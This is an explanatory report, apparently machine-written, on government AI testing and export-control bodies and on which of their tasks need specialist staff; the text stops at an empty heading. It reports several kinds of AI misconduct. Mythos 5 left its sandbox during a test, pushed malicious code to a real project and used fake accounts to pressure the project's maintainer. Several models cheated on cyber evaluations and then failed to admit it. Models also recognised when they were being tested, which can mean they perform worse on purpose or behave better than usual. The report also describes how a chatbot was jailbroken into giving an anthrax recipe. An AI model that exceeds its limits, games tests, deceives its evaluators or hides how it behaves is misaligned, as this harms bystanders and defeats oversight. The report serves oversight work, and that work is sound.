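# Government capacity to test frontier AI models and enforce AI export controls: which tasks need specialist technical staff

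## The government bodies that test AI models and control AI exports

Two kinds of government agency deal with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testing bodies examine whether these models could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Export-control agencies decide which foreign buyers may receive the advanced chips that companies use to train and run the models, and in some cases who abroad may use computing services or the models themselves.

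Britain and the United States set up their AI testing bodies in November 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with institutes modelled on Britain's. Export controls are decades older and compulsory, and governments enforce them through licences, investigators and penalties. Much of the work in both fields is ordinary administration, but only engineers and scientists can do some of it, and governments struggle to hire and keep them.

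### The American testing body

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Below, "CAISI" refers to the body under all of these names.

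The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, from June 2025, and NIST's autumn 2026 web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, list nearly identical duties for the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though the web page uses "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors and other covert behaviour, helps write voluntary standards, and argues abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

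The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks. NIST's recruitment notice from that December, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, groups them into security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global AI competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. In the projects it describes, staff measure how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. They also test whether models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, evaluate models that design biological molecules, check whether popular benchmarks are statistically sound, and look for foreign political bias.

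Access to unreleased models depends on the developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of American developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement does not break down the total, so it may mix quick checks with long studies.

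No company has to sign a testing agreement with CAISI, and no one has to act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) describes CAISI as having strong technical talent but no power to make developers or the rest of the federal government listen. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models (Straight Arrow News, *Third AI leader out in a year*). CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, but its findings had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Commerce could compel Anthropic because the order was an export control.

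The House science committee has unanimously advanced a bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer expected the bill to let CAISI continue roughly its current work, with more protection against a hostile administration. CAISI currently has only an acting director, and some of its officials answer informally to the White House.

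### The British and European testing bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, linked the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute's website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but a parliamentary report of November 2026 refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the website probably predates a reorganisation of ministries.

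According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers and has over 100 technical staff. The agreements are voluntary, like the American ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that UK AISI is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that a company will act when the institute's assessment is less favourable than its own.

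The weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which the institute reported that Anthropic had let no organisation outside the United States use its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister said testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way. Britain had no legal remedy, and even a team of a hundred specialists can do very little while a foreign government persuades a few companies to withhold their models.

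The European Union's AI Office was created by the European Commission in January 2024, inside its directorate for digital policy. The Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, though many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. The Office's authority comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

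Britain, by contrast, has no dedicated AI law, although IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that its AI minister has left open the possibility of one. The European Commission may evaluate a model only when documents do not settle whether the company has complied, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union. The voluntary agreements, when they work, go further by letting the British and American governments test every new model before release. The Commission also has to find people who can run its evaluations, and the AI Act's provision for outside experts suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

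### What the testing budgets count

Press accounts differ on the size of the funding gap between the American and British bodies, and their figures measure different things. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

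| Body | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Money from Congress for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before | FedScoop |
| CAISI | About $15 million | The same $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund | Transformer |
| UK AISI | £66 million | Planned research and development budget for 2025/26 | DSIT |
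| UK AISI | £60 million a year | Planned budget from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations | DSIT |
| UK AISI | £120 million | Additional investment announced in October 2026, with no period stated | HM Treasury |

DSIT (2025) published the official British figures in its research spending plans, warning that final spending may differ. The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts it to $161 million. At the same rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million. The ratio of nearly six matches a comparison of the older £66 million, about $89 million, with $15 million.

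One-eighth is the better figure for regular funding because the loan covers only two years, but it probably understates the difference in resources. The AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity separately from its annual funding, and the new £120 million would raise its yearly budget by half if spread over four years. Press reports also give a total of £360 million in government backing, but that figure has no stated period, so it cannot be compared with an annual budget.

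Staff numbers are less certain. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that comparison is based on UK AISI's hundred or so technical staff, CAISI had about thirty people for its seventeen assigned tasks.

### The American export-control agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. The department set it up in 1987 as the Bureau of Export Administration, and it took its present name in 2002. BIS writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and licenses their export. These goods include advanced chips.

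Exporters must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they ship a controlled item to a restricted destination or buyer. BIS has special agents with law-enforcement authority who investigate violations and pursue criminal and administrative penalties. It also maintains the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Its officials carry out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an item is where, and with whom, the exporter said it would be. They may do this before they grant a licence or after the goods have shipped.

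The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review licence applications to BIS, and each recommends independently whether to approve, deny or return them. Disagreements go up through a formal dispute process, after which BIS records the final decision.

The most detailed account of BIS's resources is *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, BIS's annual funding roughly doubled, rising by $97 million to about $190 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The office that writes rules and reviews licences grew by only one position, from 217 to 218. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and a new office concerned with foreign technology in American supply chains, a separate task from export control, had 104. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the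 585 positions were vacant.

BIS had many times CAISI's budget and staff. But the part of BIS that defines advanced chips and decides who may buy them was no larger than a decade earlier, even though controls on Russia and China had greatly increased its work.

### Five functions, and the steps that need specialists

Between them, these bodies have five functions: testing, risk judgement, rule-writing, licensing and enforcement. Testers find out what a model can do. Officials then judge how likely and how serious harm is, given the model's safeguards and the people who might misuse it. Rule-writers set the technical limits above which a chip or a model needs a licence, and licensing officers decide on individual applications. Enforcement staff look for goods that have reached prohibited users and build cases against those responsible. CAISI and UK AISI test models and advise on risk. BIS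 writes the rules, issues the licences and enforces them. The European AI Office judges risk, enforces the AI Act and can test models when it needs to.

Each function consists of steps that differ in the skill they require. A step is specialist-dependent if a capable generalist official could not do it to a usable standard, even with written guidance.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article published in The Indian Express, describes four experts at UK AISI asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a detailed recipe. A generalist official could have asked the opening question from a script, but would have recorded the refusal and wrongly reported that the safeguards held. Building and directing the automated attack took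 people who understand how such models fail.

A diligent official can learn to screen licence applications against a watch list without a background in chip design or machine learning. BIS officials compare the names on the form with names already on file, and they can follow written instructions on what counts as a match and when to pass a doubtful case to a colleague. The work needs care, and a missed name can have grave consequences.

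## How a government team tests what a model can do

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, along with tools such as a command line, and measure how many it completes. The work begins with a negotiation and ends with a report that a minister can use, and it requires people from several professions. For CAISI alone, NIST has advertised for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber-security and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, and measurement scientists.

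### Agreeing access and choosing the question

Before testing an unreleased model, the agency and the developer agree on what the testers will receive. Commercial models usually run behind classifiers that block dangerous requests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 says the institute can switch these classifiers off because developers treat it as a trusted partner.

Testers also ask for the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. That text can be commercially sensitive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read complete transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones.

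The official who negotiates access to the model has to know which access terms would change the test results. Without that knowledge, they might accept an ordinary customer account, and the tests would then measure the filters rather than what the model can do. They might also accept an early version that the developer later changes, and the findings would then apply to a model that was never released to the public.

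Next the team chooses a question. A minister may want to know whether a model is dangerous, but no test measures that directly, so specialists test something they can observe, such as whether the model can take control of a simulated company network without human help. They also need tasks of the right difficulty, because a test that is too easy can make different models look much alike. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave four models GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, and all four scored between 87 and 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the same four scored between 41 and 78 per cent.

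### Building the tasks and a safe place to run them

Government teams write many of their own tasks, partly because a model's training data may include public tasks and their answers. Writing new tasks is expensive. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, of which $24.6 million would pay for developing evaluations and standards. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would take another $13.7 million.

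IFP seems optimistic in expecting a finished test to last for many years and free its builders for other work. GPQA-Diamond already separates the leading models poorly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

Someone also has to check that each task has a solution. In hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, a configuration error made one task impossible. The model kept trying and, according to AISI, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A tester who could not solve the task personally might have counted the failure against the model's ability.

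The tasks run inside a sandbox, a computer environment that engineers seal off so the model's actions cannot affect anything else. For hacking tests, they often build a cyber range, a simulated network that mimics a real organisation's. This is security engineering, where small mistakes can break the isolation. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations by one outside company. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

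Information can also leak into the sandbox. In April 2026, UK AISI's engineers put an AI agent in a sandbox on their own research platform and tried to hide where it was. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A generalist who saw no obvious way out of the sandbox would probably not have looked for the clues the agent used.

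### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test. A language model on its own only produces text, so software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and condenses the model's notes when they grow too long. Testers adjust the scaffold, instructions, tools and computing budget, then run the tasks again.

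Evaluators usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and the cap alone can change the result. UK AISI found that raising it changed agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. Limits on how much text a model can handle at once can have a similar effect. In one UK AISI test, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 often reached that limit, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that longer runs might have produced higher figures for it.

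An elicitation specialist reads the model's failed attempts and works out what went wrong. The model may not have known how to solve the task, or it may have run out of budget or received a garbled error message from a tool. A non-specialist would probably run the model once with the default settings and report the score as its ability. The team also has to judge when further work on the setup is unlikely to change the result, because there is no rule for when to stop. The protocol for elicitation experiments that UK AISI published in July 2025 helps, but the person following it still has to think of improvements to try.

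### Running the tests, reading transcripts and scoring

Staff who run a large evaluation have to keep hundreds of long jobs going and notice when one fails for reasons unrelated to the model. CAISI, for example, left one benchmark out of its DeepSeek cost comparison because of technical problems with another model's run. If nobody had caught those problems, a fault in the testing system could have been mistaken for a property of the model.

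Each run leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their output. According to IFP, evaluators may have to go through hundreds of pages of reasoning to find out whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Software can search the transcripts, but someone has to decide what to search for and check whether the search missed anything.

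A list of passes and fails is not enough, because models can cheat. UK AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, probed the scoring software, attacked systems outside the task or guessed. When the testers asked, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating also badly compromised a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

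To find the cheating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a second AI model as a monitor and had staff review transcripts by hand. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had already identified. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as minimums. Scoring depends on this work, because a model that finds an answer online has not shown that it can break into a system. Counting such answers as successes would overstate the model's ability, which is the opposite of the error caused by skipping elicitation.

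### How uncertain is a score?

Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks, or 60 per cent. A different set of 40 tasks would probably give a slightly different score. Statisticians measure this chance variation with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 7.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 45 to 75 per cent.

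An engineer then improves the scaffold, perhaps by fixing a tool that cut off long outputs, and the same model solves 30 of the 40 tasks, or 75 per cent. If the minister restricts any model that scores above 70 per cent, this model would have avoided restriction under the first result.

The interval would not have kept the minister from being misled, because it accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for the choice of scaffold. A larger test with the old scaffold could have been even more misleading. With 240 successes in 400 tasks, the interval would be about 55 to 65 per cent, which seems to rule out a score above 70. But that interval would apply only to the old scaffold, and an attacker could use a better one.

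Testing both setups on the same tasks makes it easier to tell whether the new scaffold helped. With a separate set of 40 tasks for each, the interval for the 15-point gain would run from about −5 to +35 points, so the new scaffold might have made no difference. With the same 40 tasks, the team can look only at those where the result changed. If the new scaffold solved the original 24 and six more, all six changes favoured it, and the interval for the gain shrinks to about 4 to 26 points. If the setups were equally good, six changes would all go the same way only about 3 per cent of the time.

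The score would also rise from 24 to 30 if the new scaffold solved 12 tasks that the old one failed but failed six that the old one solved. The interval would again run from about −5 to +35 points, and an engineer would want to know why the new scaffold failed those six.

Repeated attempts can also make a result look more precise than it is. If the model tries each of the 40 tasks five times, the team has 200 results, and putting 200 into the formula gives an interval of only about 7 points either side. This is too narrow because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. UK AISI has published statistical software, HiBayES, that accounts for this kind of grouping, but the user has to know that the results are grouped. Trying twenty scaffolds on the same tasks and reporting only the best score is also a mistake, because some of its lead will be luck. A careful team holds back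 some tasks and tests the best scaffold on those.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates these choices. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and CAISI did not need the developer's consent. CAISI's staff ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that they had set the model up correctly.

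CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, so it could not pick tests by their results. It gave every model the same kind of scaffold and the same computing budget. The table shows five of the nine benchmarks and the overall score.

| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
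| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Overall score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, weighting each field equally, and converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point gain roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, so it would have about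 a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, since V4 Pro did worst on hacking puzzles, private programming tasks and abstract reasoning, which DeepSeek had left out of its report. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

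A non-specialist summarising CAISI's report might say only that DeepSeek's model is eight months behind. UK AISI put the same model and another open one, GLM-5.2, only four to seven months behind on hacking. Both estimates can be right, because CAISI averaged five fields and UK AISI tested one. DeepSeek's 32 per cent on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. CAISI also held the scaffold and budget fixed, so its results are good for comparing models but less useful for judging what a well-equipped attacker could do with any one of them. Officials who use the size of the American lead to argue about chip exports need someone who can explain these differences.

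### When a test reached real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. The developers' filters were off in all 122 runs, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, UK AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

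The activity began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice it until the 28th, when general network monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the other testing incidents disclosed that summer also took days to detect, and some took weeks or months.

The institute's October account examines why the model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly instead, it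 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but even the low end is far too high for a test with access to real systems. The researchers note that such limits would normally appear in the main instructions, which a model might follow more reliably.

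They call the behaviour "motivated reasoning" because the model kept finding poor reasons to believe that its targets were simulated, which always favoured carrying on. Other models did some of the same things. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

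A generalist running the test might have written a clear instruction to stay within bounds and assumed that would be enough. The replays show why engineers have to enforce the limit in the network itself. Blocking all internet access would be simpler, but a hacking test run that way may understate what a model can do. UK AISI is now building controls that allow some connections and block others, along with monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

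The incident also had less technical causes. Mistakes in some of the instructions made it appear to the agent that it could not solve the task without going outside it. The institute admits that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Preventing this takes people who check every task before a run, and a senior researcher who knows the latest models well enough to see when a precaution has become too weak.

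The clean-up needed specialists too. UK AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. The institute has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI has about a hundred technical staff. A much smaller team would need the same skills to run the test safely, and would have fewer people to spare for an investigation.

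### Models that suspect they are being tested

Many models now notice signs that a task is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities or behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, says this awareness makes evaluations weaker evidence and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding it.

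UK AISI's recent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and seven other models shows how hard test results can be to interpret. It measured what a model chooses to do, but in a setting much like that of a test of what a model can do. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to find out why.

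| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
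| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier, which the percentages alone don't show.

GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, the model wrote, correctly, that its tools' results were fabricated. It may have attacked because no real person could be harmed, in which case the test overstates the danger. But the targets were still outside its instructions, and Mythos 5 had given the same justification in July when its target was a real person. The researchers therefore recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation.

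The low figures for Anthropic's newer models could understate how often they would misbehave outside a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models did so much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training. The published results cannot settle the disagreement, because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both their training and their awareness of being tested.

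OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Testers therefore can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes models look better, or treat every good result as an upper limit. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

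Researchers separate these effects by making scenarios more realistic, varying the clues, questioning the model afterwards and comparing its behaviour with records of ordinary use. This is experimental research, and it is getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues had already left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident, because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. In the 100 simulated challenges, about eight in nine of its runs contained a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so few runs could show how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Even the remaining runs are doubtful evidence, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

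## How test results become a judgement of risk

A model that solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks may be a serious danger or hardly any danger, depending on who would use it, what they could already do without it, and what obstacles they would face. The score doesn't include this information, so officials have to supply it before a minister can act on the result. Much of it comes from people who know more about disease or computer crime than about AI.

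### From capability to harm

Assessors first consider who might misuse the model and what they lack. A foreign intelligence service already has skilled hackers and mostly wants to save their time, while a lone amateur may have little more than a motive. The assessors then ask whether the model supplies what is missing. UK AISI's experts showed that a chatbot's safeguards could fail by getting it to produce a recipe for anthrax. But a trained microbiologist might gain little from such a recipe, and an amateur could not tell whether it was right and would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

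Government testers often switch off the developer's filters, so the assessor has to account for their effect on real users. A filter that stops a casual user may only delay a determined one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The assessor also has to consider obstacles outside the model, such as suppliers who check their customers, and finally how much harm an attacker could do after getting past every obstacle.

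Suppose N people a year try to cause some kind of harm. Each succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and each success does damage H. The model then adds roughly N × (p₁ − p₀) × H to the expected damage each year. The test score is only evidence about p₁, and it can be misleading.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has five hard steps and an amateur has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. One model makes a single step certain, which doubles the total to about 6 per cent. Another raises the chance at every step to 80 per cent, which raises the total to about 33 per cent. The first model would get full marks on a test of its one step, yet the second is far more dangerous. If there is also a sixth step where the amateur has a 2 per cent chance and no model can help, the total stays below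 1 per cent even with the second model. These calculations treat the steps as independent, which is a simplification, because a careful person tends to do better at all of them.

Few of these quantities come from testing AI. Intelligence analysts and police can best estimate N, though their estimate is often a guess. Subject experts estimate the chances of success, and epidemiologists or economists estimate the damage. A capable general official can collect the estimates and write them up, and deciding how much risk is acceptable is a minister's job. But neither could work out from a transcript which step most amateurs would fail at.

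### What biologists add

Making a biological weapon takes physical work, and a chatbot can only advise the person doing it. A biologist designing a test therefore starts with a realistic scenario that specifies the person's training, the equipment they could get, and the point at which people like that usually fail. Without this scenario, the test might ask for facts found in any textbook, and the model would score well whether or not it could help that person.

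Biologists also judge whether an answer would work. Instructions can be accurate sentence by sentence and still fail because they omit something practitioners learn by doing. A generalist with an answer key would pass those instructions, and would fail a workable answer that departs from the key. Marking is harder still when CAISI tests models that design biological molecules, because a non-biologist cannot tell a useful design from a useless one.

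Some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Governments have records of old weapons programmes and intelligence on what specific groups have attempted, so an expert with a security clearance may know that a published method fails, or that earlier attempts lacked a detail that looks unimportant. Few people have that clearance, expertise in biology and a working knowledge of AI. Those who do may be unable to explain their reasons to the developer whose model they are judging.

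### Measuring how much a model helps people

In a human uplift study, researchers try to measure p₁ − p₀ directly. They randomly divide people into two groups, let one use AI models and the other only ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare how many in each group succeed at the same tasks.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear result from a trial of practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to use AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed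 the whole sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a large effect. The standard-error formula gives a range for the true difference from about 9 percentage points against the AI group to 6 points in its favour, so the models might still have nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent in the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

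An official who had seen only the plans or the models' scores on biology questions would probably have expected a bigger effect. But the trial offers little reassurance today because current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Uplift studies are prone to this problem because they require a laboratory, supervisors and months of work, and developers release new models in the meantime. A result for novices is also weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist. CAISI's recruitment notice lists uplift studies among its projects too, but the ones it describes measure productivity rather than misuse.

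### What security experts add

An AI agent can carry out an entire hacking attack on a simulated network without human help, so testers can watch a complete attack instead of guessing how useful the model's advice would be. They still have to judge how closely the simulation resembles a real target. It may have no defenders, or its flaws may be ones that most companies fixed years ago. People who have attacked or defended real networks are best placed to notice such differences.

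They also know what attackers can already do. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren and Nguyen give reasons to doubt that a strong hacking score always means much more crime. Ferren argues that ransomware gangs may find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords or ready-made malware than to build attacks with AI, and that China's hackers already get into poorly defended infrastructure with ease. In such cases p₀ is already high, so a better model adds little. The same model could add a lot against a well-defended target, where p₀ is close to zero.

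The damage also depends on the defenders. Ferren notes that finding a flaw is often the easy part, and that many water plants and school districts struggle to install fixes. A security expert can estimate how many organisations run the faulty program and how long they will take to update it. A tester who counts only the flaws found would give a bug in an obscure program the same weight as one in software that half the country's hospitals use.

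Intelligence agencies may know which flaws foreign services already exploit and how quickly their own hackers could do a model's work without it. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. It has used Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

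Nguyen thinks developers and security officials need each other. In his view, developers tend to see existential risk everywhere without the experience to judge which dangers can be acted on. Security officials also see risk everywhere, but lack the technical depth to tell a new threat from a familiar one.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

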